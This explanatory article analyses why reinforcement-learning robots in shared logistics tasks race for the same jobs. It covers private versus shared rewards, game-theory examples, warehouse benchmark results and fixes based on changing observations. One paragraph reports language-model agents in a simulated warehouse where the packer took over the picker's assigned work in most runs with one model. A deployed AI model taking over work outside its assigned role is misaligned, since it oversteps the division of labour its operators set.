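# When reinforcement learning agents trained to share logistics work race each other for it: causes, detection and remedies

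## Agents that share a pool of transport jobs

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several robots, drones or vehicles by trial and error in a shared environment, where each one's results depend partly on what the others do. Transport work is one of its standard applications. For example, a warehouse keeps a list of shelves that people at a packing station need, and a team of robots has to fetch them. Each robot chooses its own moves using a rule it learned in training, and nobody assigns it a particular shelf.

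Suppose two such robots are free and two shelves are on the list. One shelf is ten cells from the first robot and twelve from the second. The other is farther away, in a different aisle. Both robots drive to the near shelf. The first robot lifts it and leaves. The second arrives two moves later, finds the spot empty, and sets off for the remaining shelf twelve moves late and from the wrong side of the floor.

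Agents are racing when two or more of them head for the same job or zone at the same time, although one would suffice and other useful work is open. Racing wastes time in the warehouse whatever its cause, but stopping it requires knowing the cause, which usually lies in how the agents learned.

### Policies, rewards and returns

Strictly speaking, an agent is a decision-maker and a robot is the machine it controls. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) makes this distinction but then mostly uses the two words interchangeably, which is harmless when each robot has exactly one agent.

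An agent's policy is the learned rule that turns what it observes into its next action, such as turning left or lifting a shelf. After each action the agent receives a number called a reward. A designer might set it at 1 for a delivery and 0 for everything else. Training starts from a policy that picks actions at random, and the learning algorithm then shifts the policy towards actions that led to more reward. An episode is one complete run, from a starting layout to a stopping point, and an agent's return is the total reward it collects over an episode. If the reward leaves out wasted driving, then wasted driving lowers the return only by taking up time the agent could have used for deliveries.

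Designers usually discount later rewards, multiplying each one by a factor γ (a little below 1) for every step before it arrives. With γ = 0.99, a delivery with a reward of 1 adds about 0.82 to the return at step 20 and about 0.67 at step 40. A near shelf is therefore worth more than a far one even when the rewards are equal.

The usual mathematical model for several learners at once is the Markov game. Its state is everything true of the warehouse at one moment: where the robots are, what they carry, which shelves are on the list. Each agent gets an observation, which may show only part of that state. All agents act at the same time, and their actions together form the joint action. The state and the joint action fix the probabilities of the next state, and then each agent gets its own reward. Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht (2020), in *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement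 Learning*, write the return of agent *i* over an episode of length *T* as

$$G^i=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\, r^i_t$$

where $r^i_t$ is the reward that agent *i* receives at step *t*. The superscript *i* matters most here. There is one return per agent, and each agent's reward depends on the joint action, so a robot can drive a perfect route to a shelf and earn nothing because another robot lifted it first. A solution, in their formulation, is a set of policies in which each agent's policy earns it the highest expected return it can get, given the policies of the others.

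The owner of the warehouse presumably cares about the total across all agents. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, similarly look for the joint policy with the highest expected discounted sum of all the agents' rewards. Whether the individual goal and the team goal agree depends on who gets the reward, because the definition of a Markov game doesn't require them to.

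### Private and shared reward

A private reward goes only to the agent whose action earned it, while a shared reward goes equally to every agent. Albrecht and colleagues give the example of a warehouse with a hundred robots, where each robot might get a positive reward when it completes an order itself, or all hundred might get one when any robot completes an order.

The same authors describe how private reward can lead agents to compete in level-based foraging, a grid game in which agents collect items and some items take several agents to lift. Only the agents that take part in a collection are rewarded. They point out that this gives agents an incentive to try to reach items before the others do, even though they need the others' help with the heavier ones.

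Mixtures are possible too. *Sequence Pathfinder*, a warehouse path-finding paper, has a simulator with a setting for each pure case and a third setting in between. *Sequence Pathfinder for Multi-Agent Pickup and Delivery in the Warehouse* (2025) defines the in-between reward as

$$\tilde R^i_t=\alpha R^i_t+(1-\alpha)\sum_{j\neq i}R^j_t$$

so that α sets the weight on the agent's own reward. At α = 1 the reward is private. At α = ½ an agent's own deliveries and everyone else's count equally, which makes it a shared reward in all but scale. (Below ½, the formula pays an agent more for a teammate's delivery than for its own, which is an odd thing to want.)

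When agents share a reward, an agent that stands still while its teammates deliver receives as much as they do, so the learning algorithm has to determine whose actions produced the reward. This is called the credit assignment problem. It does not always prevent learning. Christianos and colleagues gave every agent the sum of the individual rewards in the easiest version of their warehouse task, and agents learning separately still learned the task.

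### Who learns from what

A single controller could avoid duplicate trips by choosing every robot's action, but the number of joint actions grows quickly as robots are added. For three robots with six actions each, Albrecht and colleagues count 6³ = 216 joint actions for the controller to choose from at every step, compared with six for a robot that decides alone. Each extra robot multiplies the number of joint actions by six. Some settings also rule out a central controller, such as those where robots cannot stay connected to one. So researchers often train policies that each robot can run using only its own observations.

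In independent learning, each agent learns from its own experience and treats the other agents as part of the environment. This is simple, but the environment keeps changing because the other agents are learning too. Centralised training with decentralised execution partly addresses this problem. During training, usually in simulation, the algorithm may use information from all the agents to shape each agent's policy. Once the robots are at work, each agent acts only on its local observations, and no dispatcher assigns the jobs.

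*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020) compared these approaches on a simulated warehouse. With four robots in a small layout, an algorithm with centralised training (MAPPO) reached an average return of 49.4, and its independent counterpart (IPPO) reached 31.8, though with a wide spread between runs. With two robots, the figures were 21.2 and 20.2. The paper attributes the advantage of centralised training to narrow passages, where four robots have to coordinate to avoid getting stuck, while two rarely meet.

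Parameter sharing is a separate choice, in which all agents use one trained network as their policy. Papoudakis and colleagues also give the network a label for each agent, so that the agents can still behave differently. Averaged over their algorithms, sharing raised returns in every environment except some small matrix games. The gains were largest where rewards were scarce, which makes sense because the network learns from every agent's experience. But sharing experience without sharing a policy can work better. Christianos and colleagues kept a separate policy for each agent and trained each one on all the agents' data. On their hardest warehouse task, this reached final returns roughly 160% higher than a single shared network and 70% higher than independent learning.

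### The Multi-Robot Warehouse

Those warehouse results come from the Multi-Robot Warehouse, or RWARE, an open-source simulator that has become the standard example in this area. Its documentation page, *Multi-Robot Warehouse (RWARE)*, describes robots moving on a grid. A robot can turn left, turn right, drive forward, or load and unload a shelf, and the software adds a fifth action, doing nothing. An empty robot can pass under standing shelves, but a loaded one must keep to the corridors. If two robots try to enter the same cell, the simulator gives priority to the one that is also blocking others, and otherwise picks arbitrarily.

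By default, a robot observes only the 3×3 square around itself. It can detect other robots, their headings, shelves, and whether each shelf is on the request list. The two robots in the opening example would need a wider view, which the software allows. With the default view, they could not detect a distant shelf and head for it, but they could still both search the same aisle.

The list holds a fixed number of requested shelves, by default one per robot. A robot earns a reward of 1 for delivering a requested shelf to a goal location, and the simulator then adds another randomly chosen shelf to the list. Rewards are rare because picking up a shelf earns nothing and a robot must find an empty place for the old shelf before it can fetch the next. A shelf stays on the list until it is delivered, so by default, once one robot in a team of two has picked up a requested shelf, only one other is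 left to collect. The "easy" variants double the number of requests and the "hard" ones halve it. A hard warehouse with two robots therefore has only one request at a time, and two robots chasing it are not racing in the sense defined above, because no other requested shelf is waiting.

Studies that use RWARE differ in who receives the reward of 1, so knowing that a method was tested on RWARE isn't enough to know whether the robots had anything to gain from beating each other to a shelf. Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026), in *Coordination Matters*, note that the simulator natively provides individual rewards, which they add together into a team reward over episodes of 500 steps. Papoudakis and colleagues likewise gave all agents identical rewards. Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, count RWARE among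 fully cooperative tasks, which by their definition have a shared reward. InstaDeep's *robot warehouse*, a faster rewrite of the simulator, gives one shared reward and ends the episode when two robots collide. *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses that version.

*The Multi-Robot Warehouse and Level-Based Foraging Environments*, a blog post by the simulator's developers, describes RWARE as a task in which "no agent can benefit at the expense of another", and gives this as the reason for scoring a team by the sum of its returns. The sum is a sensible score, but the claim looks too strong when rewards are private. Only one robot can deliver a given shelf, and a robot that arrives late has spent part of a limited episode on a trip that earns no reward. A new request follows every delivery, so there is always more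 work, which reduces the rivalry but doesn't remove it.

Drone delivery and automated guided vehicles are the other common settings. For drones, the jobs are parcels or pickup points on a map, and a wasted flight uses up battery as well as time. Automated guided vehicles are driverless carts that carry goods around warehouses and factories, often alongside people, as in *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Logistics with Robotic and Human Co-Workers* (2022). When a cart needs a picker to meet it at the shelf, both agents should go to the same place.

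Most research on all three happens in simulation. *JaxRobotarium* (2025) is a partial exception. In it, Jain, Liu and colleagues adapted the RWARE task, among others, for small physical robots and ran more than 200 real deployments of policies trained purely in simulation. Many combinations of task and algorithm did about as well on hardware as in simulation, but some did noticeably differently.

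### Competitive behaviour and redundancy

Racing can be competitive or redundant. Competitive racing persists because each agent gains by getting there before another. Redundant racing brings no private gain and happens because the agents lack information or have failed to coordinate. The tracks on the warehouse floor may look identical in both cases. The racing is competitive if a robot's own return would fall, given how the other robot behaves, when it went to the other shelf instead of the contested one, and redundant if its return would stay the same or rise. Both kinds can occur in the same team, for instance when robots with private rewards also cannot see each other coming.

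Shared reward removes the private gain, but it doesn't guarantee coordination. Papoudakis and colleagues included a small game that comes close to a bare version of the problem. Two agents each choose one of three options and always receive the same payoff. If one picks the first option and the other picks the third, each gets 10. If both pick the first, or both pick the third, they get a penalty. If both pick the middle option, each gets a safe 2. Perfect coordination over 25 rounds is worth 250. With no penalty, all nine algorithms reached 250 or very nearly so. With a penalty of 25 or more, they all ended up at about 50, the total for choosing the safe option every round, so the agents did not learn to split the two good options between them even though they had no reason to compete.

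In division of labour, agents serve different jobs or zones at the same time, whether or not their roles are fixed. Two robots that swap aisles every few minutes are dividing the labour as long as they are not both in the same aisle. The agents must also do some work, so a team that avoids racing by standing still is not dividing the labour. Cardei and colleagues accordingly treat "interference and redundancy" and "participation and division of labor" as separate things to measure. Their first category is broader than redundancy as defined here because it includes robots getting in each other's way. For example, two robots that block a corridor on the way to different shelves interfere with each other but are not racing.

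Published papers often use "competition" more loosely, for any case where agents converge on one target, whether or not any of them gains by it. A reader has to look at the reward to find out which kind they mean. Papers also tend to call the behaviour "emergent", meaning that nobody programmed it or asked for it. For example, RWARE's rules give a reward of 1 for a delivery and contain no instruction to beat another robot to a shelf, so any racing comes out of training.

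## How payment for completed jobs makes racing pay

Two robots may race for the same job even when each can observe the whole floor and the other's destination. Rewarding each robot for the jobs it completes itself is enough to cause this, provided that one job is worth much more than the alternative.

### A game with two zones

Suppose zone A holds a job worth 10 and zone B a job worth 4. Two robots are equally far from A and equally far from B. Each picks a zone, both set off at once, and the first to arrive collects the whole reward. If they arrive together, a coin toss decides who gets it. Each robot has time for one trip. The table gives the expected rewards, with the first robot's reward before the second's.

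| | Second robot goes to A | Second robot goes to B |
|---|---|---|
| **First robot goes to A** | 5, 5 | 10, 4 |
| **First robot goes to B** | 4, 10 | 2, 2 |

If the second robot goes to A, the first gets 5 by going there too and 4 by going to B. If the second robot goes to B, the first gets 10 at A and 2 at B. Zone A is better for the first robot either way, which game theorists call a dominant strategy. The same is true for the second robot, so both go to A and the team earns 10 instead of the 14 it would have earned by splitting up.

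The result depends on how far apart the two jobs are in value. Call them *a* and *b*, with *a* the larger. Against a rival at B, going to A is always better. Against a rival at A, racing is worth *a*/2 and the free job is worth *b*, so racing dominates whenever

$$b<\frac{a}{2}$$

If B were worth 6, a robot that expected a rival at A would do better by going to B. Each robot would still prefer to be the one at A, and the rewards don't determine which one should go there.

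Splitting up is better for the team, but the robot that avoids A gets 4, which is less than the 5 it expects from racing. If the robots take turns at A over many rounds, they average 7 each. The game isn't a prisoner's dilemma, because there both players would be better off if both gave up the selfish choice, whereas here the robots get only 2 each if both avoid A.

Robots that learn by trial and error can reach this outcome without any model of their rival. At the start of training both choose at random, so a trip to A earns 7.5 on average and a trip to B earns 3. The learning algorithm therefore shifts both policies towards A. As the rival goes to A more often, the average for A falls towards 5 and the average for B rises towards 4, so a trip to A always earns more on average.

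### Distance and second chances

This result depends heavily on the coin toss. A robot with probability *p* of winning the race expects 10*p* from going to A, so racing beats a free job worth 4 only if *p* is above 0.4. A robot that is clearly farther from A should take the free job instead. In the warehouse example at the start, the second robot was two cells farther from the near shelf than the first. If it had known that the first robot was heading there, it would have expected a larger private reward from going to the other shelf. Payment alone therefore can't explain that race, and missing information probably played a part.

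RWARE gives the same reward for every requested shelf, so a shelf is worth more only if it is quicker to deliver. A longer trip delays the reward and also keeps the robot from making other deliveries. The delay alone would rarely make racing the dominant choice, because with a discount factor of 0.99, a delivery has to take about 69 steps longer to lose half its value. But when there is always more work, a job that takes more than twice as long yields less than half as much reward per step, and differences of that size are common on a warehouse floor.

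The loser of a race can usually still do the other job. Suppose it does, and the delay cuts the reward at B from 4 to 3.6. Each of two racing robots has an even chance of winning, so each expects 6.8. The team gets 13.6, only slightly less than the 14 it would earn by splitting. But a robot that goes straight to B while its rival goes to A still gets only 4. With the same 10% loss from delay, racing dominates until B is worth about 91% of A, up from 50% when the loser gets nothing. The second chance therefore reduces the team's loss from each race but makes the robots more likely to gain by racing. The team's loss grows again if new jobs keep arriving, because the late robot is then late for the next job as well.

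### Changing only the reward

An early experiment with the video game *Pong* showed how much the reward alone can change what agents learn. In *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015) trained two independent learners, one for each paddle. When a player got +1 for scoring and its opponent got −1, as in the ordinary game, the agents learned to score and to serve quickly. The researchers then changed the reward for scoring to −1, so both players lost a point whenever the ball went out. The agents learned to keep the ball in play for a long time, mostly by passing it straight across.

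They also learned to put off serving, since playing could only bring penalties. *Pong* is more competitive than transport work, because under the ordinary rules every point one player wins is a point the other loses, while two robots in a warehouse compete only for the jobs they both want.

Language models can respond to individual rewards without any training on the task. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) simulated a warehouse with one model as the picker and another as the packer. An agent earned 10 points for each operation it completed and lost 0.1 points per second while idle. The packer was faster, so it often had nothing to pack. It took over some of the picker's work in nine of ten runs with gemini-2.5-flash, but in none of ten runs with gpt-4o-mini. These models responded to a prompt, and the points didn't alter their weights,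 whereas rewards shape a trained robot policy over many episodes. The packer also had no packing left to do, so this was job-stealing more than racing.

### Sharing the reward, and what it costs

Now pay both robots the team's total in the two-zone game. If both go to A, each receives 10. If they split, each receives 14, and if both go to B, each receives 4. A robot whose teammate is heading for A now does better by going to B, so the incentive to race is gone. (There are still two equally good ways to split, and the robots have to settle on one of them.)

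The robot-team planner in *Collaborative Task and Path Planning for Heterogeneous Robotic Teams using Multi-Agent PPO* (2026) gives every robot a fixed reward when any robot solves a target, even those that did not help, expressly to prevent competition. A second reward may work against this aim. At every step, a robot near an unsolved target gets a bonus if it has one of the skills the target needs, and the bonus grows as the robot gets closer. Two robots with the same skill can both receive the bonus at the same target, so they have no reason to race each other there, but it could still draw both of them.

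The main drawback of a shared reward is the credit assignment problem, which gets harder as the team grows. Suppose each robot makes a delivery in a given minute with probability one half, independently of the others, and each delivery adds 1 to the shared reward. With one teammate, the part of the reward that doesn't come from a given robot has a variance of 0.25. With 99 teammates, that variance is about 25, so the total typically swings by about 5 because of the other robots. The learning algorithm then needs about a hundred times as many samples to estimate the effect of the given robot's choice as accurately as it would with one teammate.

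Idle agents are a related problem, which *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) calls the "lazy agent problem". In the two-zone game, a robot with a shared reward doesn't gain by idling, because it receives 10 if it idles while its teammate serves A and 14 if it serves B. But if its early trips to B mostly fail during training, it receives about 10 whether it tries or not, and the algorithm has little to learn from.

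Researchers can train robots on a shared reward and still identify the idle ones. Cardei and colleagues record which robot earned each individual reward in RWARE before summing the rewards, so they can count every robot's deliveries.

### Three rewards for guided vehicles

In an early study, *Decentralized Multi-AGV Task Allocation based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2021) compared private and shared rewards in transport work. They simulated automated guided vehicles collecting materials in a factory. Each episode had as many targets as vehicles, all at random positions, and each vehicle was supposed to reach a different target. One version had three vehicles and the other had six. The main measure was the share of targets reached over 300 test episodes.

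The private reward, "Greedy", paid each vehicle more as it got closer to a target. Li and colleagues describe it only in words. The shared reward, "MiniDist", depended on how far each target was from its nearest vehicle:

$$r_{\text{MiniDist}}=-\sum_j \min_i d_{ij}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between vehicle *i* and target *j*. If two vehicles are at the same target and the other target is 8 units away, each receives −8. Moving either vehicle towards the free target raises the reward for both.

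The formula printed in the paper reverses the indices in the version above, though the paper's wording matches that version. As printed, it adds up each vehicle's distance to its nearest target, so a whole fleet crowded onto one target would get a perfect score of 0. *Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents* (2025) uses a reward for a similar task, covering a set of landmarks, that takes the minimum over agents, as the version above does.

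Li and colleagues' own proposal added a third ingredient, an "information potential field". They divided the floor into a grid and gave each target a value of 5, each other vehicle a value of −3 and cells on the boundary a value of 0. The remaining cells took the average of their neighbours, over and over:

$$\Phi^{k+1}(u)=\frac{1}{d(u)}\sum_{v\in N(u)}\Phi^k(v)$$

where $N(u)$ is the set of cells next to cell *u*, $d(u)$ is the number of them, and *k* counts the rounds of averaging. A vehicle's potential-field reward was the value of the cell it was in.

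For example, in a corridor of five cells with a target at one end and a boundary at the other, the values settle at 5, 3.75, 2.5, 1.25 and 0. With another vehicle in the middle cell, they become 5, 1, −3, −1.5 and 0. The cell beside the target drops from 3.75 to 1, and the middle cell and the one beyond it become negative. So a vehicle earns less for approaching a target that another vehicle is already close to.

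The complete reward for vehicle *i* at step *t* was

$$r_i^t=(r_{\text{IPF}})_i^t+(r_g)_i^t+(r_c)_i^t$$

where $r_{\text{IPF}}$ is the potential-field value, $r_g$ is the same distance term as in MiniDist, and $r_c$ is −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The proposal therefore kept the shared distance term and added local guidance to it.

The experiments tested all three rewards with two learning algorithms. In MADDPG, each vehicle has its own policy network, and a separate network evaluates its actions during training using information from all the vehicles. In BiCNet, the vehicles share one set of parameters and pass information to each other inside the network. The table gives the share of targets reached.

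| Reward | 3 vehicles, MADDPG | 3 vehicles, BiCNet | 6 vehicles, MADDPG | 6 vehicles, BiCNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (private) | 88.67% | 73.56% | 46.06% | 44.56% |
| MiniDist (shared) | 88.64% | 93.03% | 69.22% | 80.44% |
| Potential field (combined) | 95.00% | 97.58% | 80.22% | 91.61% |

With three vehicles and MADDPG, the private and shared rewards performed equally well. With six vehicles, the shared reward led by 23 percentage points under MADDPG and 36 under BiCNet. Adding the potential field added about 11 more points under either algorithm. Some duplicate trips remained because two of the six MADDPG vehicles kept arriving at the same target.

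Li and colleagues attribute Greedy's poor results to "selfish" vehicles fighting over one target, and MiniDist's weaker results to "slothful" vehicles that sometimes stopped near a target without serving it. As they describe it, though, Greedy rewarded vehicles for being close to a target, whether or not they arrived first. Two vehicles at one target could both collect the reward, without losing any by sharing the target or gaining any by arriving first. A vehicle that left for a free target would have given up reward on the way. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a private reward can send vehicles to the same place, but weaker evidence about the winner-takes-all reward in the two-zone game.

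The vehicles also learned slowly from the shared reward. With BiCNet and six vehicles, the potential-field version reached about 40% of targets after 40,000 training episodes and 60% after 60,000. The MiniDist vehicles learned little of use in their first 60,000 episodes and improved sharply only after 70,000. This is consistent with the credit problem, though Li and colleagues didn't test that explanation separately. Their results tables give no spread across repeated training runs, so small differences in them are weak evidence.

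### Newer comparisons

The advantage of shared rewards is less clear in more recent tests. Le and Ta (2026), in *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs*, compared private and shared rewards in level-based foraging, the grid game in which some items take several agents to lift. They scored each method by averaging the middle half of its results over six scenarios. With the independent algorithm IPPO, the scores were nearly the same, at 0.66 for private rewards and 0.68 for shared. With MAPPO, which trains centrally, private rewards scored 0.58 and shared rewards 0.77.

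In a separate navigation task, shared rewards worked well for small teams but less well as agents were added, while private rewards scaled better. For drones, private rewards outperformed shared ones in *Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* (2026).

Le and Ta's own method counts a teammate's reward only when the agent could have affected it. In simplified form, agent *j* learns from

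$$\sum_i\ \sum_{k\ge T_{ji}}\gamma^k r^i_k$$

where $T_{ji}$ is the number of steps before *j*'s present action can influence agent *i*. For the agent's own reward this delay is zero. If a teammate is out of reach for good, the delay is infinite and its reward drops out. When all the agents are out of each other's reach, the method amounts to a private reward, and when they all affect each other at once, it amounts to a shared one. In theory the saving can be large. For *N* agents that never affect each other, Le and Ta's upper bound on the training data required is smaller than the bound for the ordinary method by a factor of about *N*.

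In foraging, the method scored 0.89 with IPPO and 0.85 with MAPPO, better than either pure reward. The agents had to learn who could affect whom, and they did almost as well as with a hand-written rule that linked agents within two cells of each other. The learned version did not improve results in a simulated combat game.

The idea suits racing, since two robots heading for the same shelf clearly affect each other, while a robot at the other end of the building mostly has little effect on either. But these scores measure the reward collected, not how often agents went for the same item.

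Private credit can also fail when there is nothing to race for. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) tests agents in a kitchen game where one must supply the ingredients. Agents received intermediate rewards for steps towards a finished dish, and the test changed who got these rewards but not the team total. With shared credit, the agents learned to cooperate. When all the credit went to the acting chef, the return fell to 0.4. In one version, useful ingredient placements fell from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode because the supplier stopped supplying once it had no share of the credit. A warehouse where one robot hands loads to another could have the same problem if only the final delivery earned a reward.

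### Paying teammates a part

A designer can also give the agent that does the job the full reward and its teammates a fraction of it. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Communicating Unexpectedness for Out-of-Distribution Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used this scheme in a modified RWARE with two robots and four requested shelves. A robot received 0.5 for delivering a shelf and another 0.5 for returning it to its place, and its teammate received 0.125 each time. The researchers wanted each robot to carry shelves itself without specifically hindering the other, and to simplify credit assignment in a task where rewards are rare.

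The two-zone game gives a rough idea of whether a quarter is enough. Let each robot receive its own reward plus a fraction β of its teammate's. Against a rival at A, racing is worth 5 + 5β and going to B is worth 4 + 10β. Going to B is better once β is above one fifth. At a quarter the two choices are worth 6.25 and 6.5, so the incentive to race has gone, but only just. With general values, racing stops being dominant when

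$$\beta>1-\frac{2b}{a}$$

If B were worth 3, β would have to exceed 0.4, so a quarter would no longer be enough. Lee and colleagues used the same payment for every method they compared, so their experiments don't show whether the payment reduced racing.

Guo and colleagues did vary the fraction, in a set of games about social dilemmas. Their formula is the *Sequence Pathfinder* mixture described earlier, except that it uses *s* instead of α and averages the other agents' rewards instead of summing them. The important quantity is the ratio of what an agent gets from a teammate's reward to what it gets from an equal reward of its own. This ratio is 0 when rewards are private and 1 when they are shared. Lee and colleagues' ratio of a quarter corresponds to *s* = 0.8 with two agents. The table gives average returns for four of the nine games.

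| Game | Ratio 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 |
| Harvest: Open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1260 | 1780 | 1310 | 970 |

Harvest: Open is perhaps the closest of these to racing for jobs. Agents eat apples, which grow back faster when more apples are nearby, so the group does better by leaving some on the tree. But an agent that leaves an apple may lose it to another agent. A ratio of 0.25 barely helped in Harvest: Open, while in Coop Mining it gave nearly the full benefit.

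In Clean Up, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river. Agents with only private rewards earned nothing. Agents did much better with a ratio of 0.5 than with full sharing, though results varied a lot between runs. Guo and colleagues suggest that keeping some private reward made it easier for agents to learn which of their actions had helped.

These games give little reason to expect one fraction to work everywhere, although none of them involves transport, and damage to a common resource is a different harm from a wasted trip. Even in the two-zone game, the fraction depends on what the jobs are worth. If B were worth only 1, a robot would have to receive more than 80% of its teammate's reward to do better by leaving A alone.

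## How limited observation and identical policies send agents to the same target

Agents can also race when none of them gains by it. A robot that cannot detect its teammate may keep choosing the same jobs and arrive second every time. Two robots running the same policy on the same observation tend to make the same choice, even when they share a reward and would both get more of it by splitting up. This is redundancy as defined at the start, and dividing the reward differently doesn't stop it.

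### Agents that succeed alone and fail together

Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied how a team can fail its task although each agent does what its designer asked of it. They treat a requirement as a specification $F$, a test that comes out true or false for a given behaviour. Write $\pi$ for the joint policy of *N* agents and $\pi_i$ for the policy of agent *i*. By their definition, the team has an emergent property when

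$$F(\pi)\neq F(\pi_1)\wedge\dots\wedge F(\pi_N)$$

The sign ∧ means "and", so the right-hand side is true only if every agent passes the test by itself. If every agent passes but the team fails, the failure must come from how the agents interact.

A designer starts from a global specification $F^*$, for example that two agents should collect all the coins on a map in as few steps as possible. The designer then has to turn this into a local specification $\hat F_i$ for each agent, mainly by choosing its reward and its observation. Together the agents meet

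$$\hat F=\hat F_1\wedge\dots\wedge\hat F_N$$

which need not be the same as $F^*$. Training adds a second error, because a learned policy usually meets even its local specification only most of the time. But the first error would remain if training were perfect, and it is the one that Altmann and colleagues blame for emergent failures. (Teams of language models have a similar problem: according to *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026), sub-agents tend to drop constraints that their own sub-task leaves out.)

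Altmann and colleagues built two small grid worlds to demonstrate this. Each has two agents, which can move up, down, left or right. A step costs an agent 1 and a target earns it 50. Agent *i* observes

$$\Omega_i(s)=\left\langle \rho(s,i),\ \underset{\text{target}}{\arg\min}\,\bigl|\rho(s,\text{target})-\rho(s,i)\bigr| \right\rangle$$

where $\rho$ gives a position in state *s* and the bars stand for the number of horizontal and vertical steps between two cells. In practice this comes to four numbers, the agent's own coordinates and those of the nearest target. It contains nothing about the other agent.

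Altmann and colleagues trained each agent alone with advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard algorithm, then ran the trained agents together. They compare this setup to a factory with machines from different vendors. They also tested planning agents, which planned routes from the full map but also took no account of each other.

Private and shared reward are identical when an agent trains alone, because its own total is also the team's total. The agents therefore had no chance to learn to beat a rival or to leave it some of the work.

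### The chase

In the first world, the coins lie along a quarter circle. The agent on the left starts equally far from the coin at the top left and the coin at the bottom right, so its reward gives it no reason to prefer either. If it heads for the bottom right, the other agent, which is closer to that coin, collects it first. The left agent's observation then switches to the next coin along the arc, but the other agent is closer to that one too and again gets there first.

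In the main example, with five coins, the left agent needed four more steps than its teammate to reach the first coin. The teammate collected all five in 20 steps while the left agent followed behind and collected none. Under the stated rewards, the left agent's score is −20. A single coin at the top would have earned it 50, so it would have done better by going elsewhere. Its chase was redundant even though each agent was rewarded only for its own coins.

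Altmann and colleagues then generated 20 layouts, each with 2 to 12 coins placed at random on the quarter circle. Both the learned agents and the planning agents showed the effect in 15 of them. The figure of 15 in 20 is not a reliable estimate for warehouses, or for agents that train together, because these agents could not detect each other and coins on an arc make it easy for one agent to stay ahead. The researchers also excluded one of the ten training runs because it failed to converge.

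### The doorway

The second world has two rooms joined by a narrow doorway. Each agent has to reach a target in the other agent's room, and both start at the same distance from the doorway. They arrive together and neither can get through. The learned agents always took their most probable action, and their observations stayed the same while they were stuck, so each kept repeating the same move. The run ended at its limit of 30 steps before either agent reached its target.

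The agents have different targets, so this is interference rather than racing. As in the chase, the cause is that each agent takes the path that would be best if it were alone. The block is worse than the chase because it stops both agents instead of wasting one agent's time.

### Changing the observation

Altmann and colleagues repaired the chase by changing how an agent measures the distance to a coin. Let $P_i(t)$ be the path from agent *i* to target *t*, drawn as a straight line on the grid, and let $|P_i(t)|$ be its length. The new distance is

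$$\lVert t-i\rVert=\begin{cases}|P_i(t)|+|P_i(j)| & \text{if another agent } j \text{ is on the path}\\ |P_i(t)| & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A coin behind another agent now counts as farther away. In the five-coin example, the teammate stood four steps along the left agent's path to the bottom-right coin. The rule added 4 to that coin's distance, which broke the tie in favour of the top left. The left agent then collected the two coins at the top and its teammate collected the other three.

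The researchers did not have to retrain the agents, because the rule only changes which coin appears in the observation. Over the 20 layouts, the mean number of steps needed to collect everything fell by at least four. However, the rule requires the other agent's position, which the original observation left out.

It also works only when one agent is in the other's way. Altmann and colleagues point out that two agents may approach a coin along paths that meet just before it, in which case the extra distance comes too late to prevent a wasted trip. If the two robots in the opening warehouse example approached the near shelf from opposite sides, neither would be in the other's path, and the rule would let both drive almost all the way there.

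For the doorway, they added an auxiliary target. When both agents are equally far from their targets, the left agent first visits an extra cell and only then heads for the door. This costs it two steps, which is enough for the agents to meet somewhere other than the doorway. Both reached their targets, in 13 steps on average. The extra cell has to be part of the training, and training was unreliable, with only six of the initial ten runs converging. (For the planning agents, the researchers made the cost of a step depend on position instead.)

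The auxiliary target works because the designer decided in advance which agent would detour. If both agents had followed the rule "make a detour when the distances are equal", and their detours were equally long, they would have met in the doorway two steps later. Even if they know everything about each other, two agents in mirror-image positions can both step aside at once.

### Two copies of the same policy

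The two-zone game shows how much this can cost a team that shares its reward. Both robots receive 10 if they both go to A, 14 if they split and 4 if they both go to B. Suppose they run the same policy, get the same observation and cannot communicate. Each goes to A with probability *p*, independently of the other. The job at A gets done unless both robots go to B, and the job at B gets done unless both go to A, so the expected team reward is

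$$V(p)=10\left[1-(1-p)^2\right]+4\left[1-p^2\right]=4+20p-14p^2$$

The slope of this curve is 20 − 28*p*, which is zero at *p* = 5/7. The best the robots can do is therefore to go to A five times in seven, and their expected reward is

$$V\!\left(\tfrac57\right)=\tfrac{78}{7}\approx 11.14$$

compared with 14 for a team that always splits. They both go to A with probability 25/49 (51%) and both go to B with probability 4/49 (8%). So they end up in the same zone 59% of the time, although neither has anything to gain from it and no identical policy would do better.

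For jobs worth *a* and *b*, the same calculation gives

$$p=\frac{a}{a+b},\qquad \text{expected loss}=\frac{ab}{a+b}$$

Robots that cannot tell themselves apart lose the largest share of the total reward when the jobs are worth the same. Two robots then choose the same job half the time and lose a quarter of the reward on average. This case applies to RWARE, which gives the same reward for every requested shelf. With private rewards, by contrast, rivals have little reason to compete over equal jobs, and racing was the dominant choice only when one job was worth less than half as much as the other.

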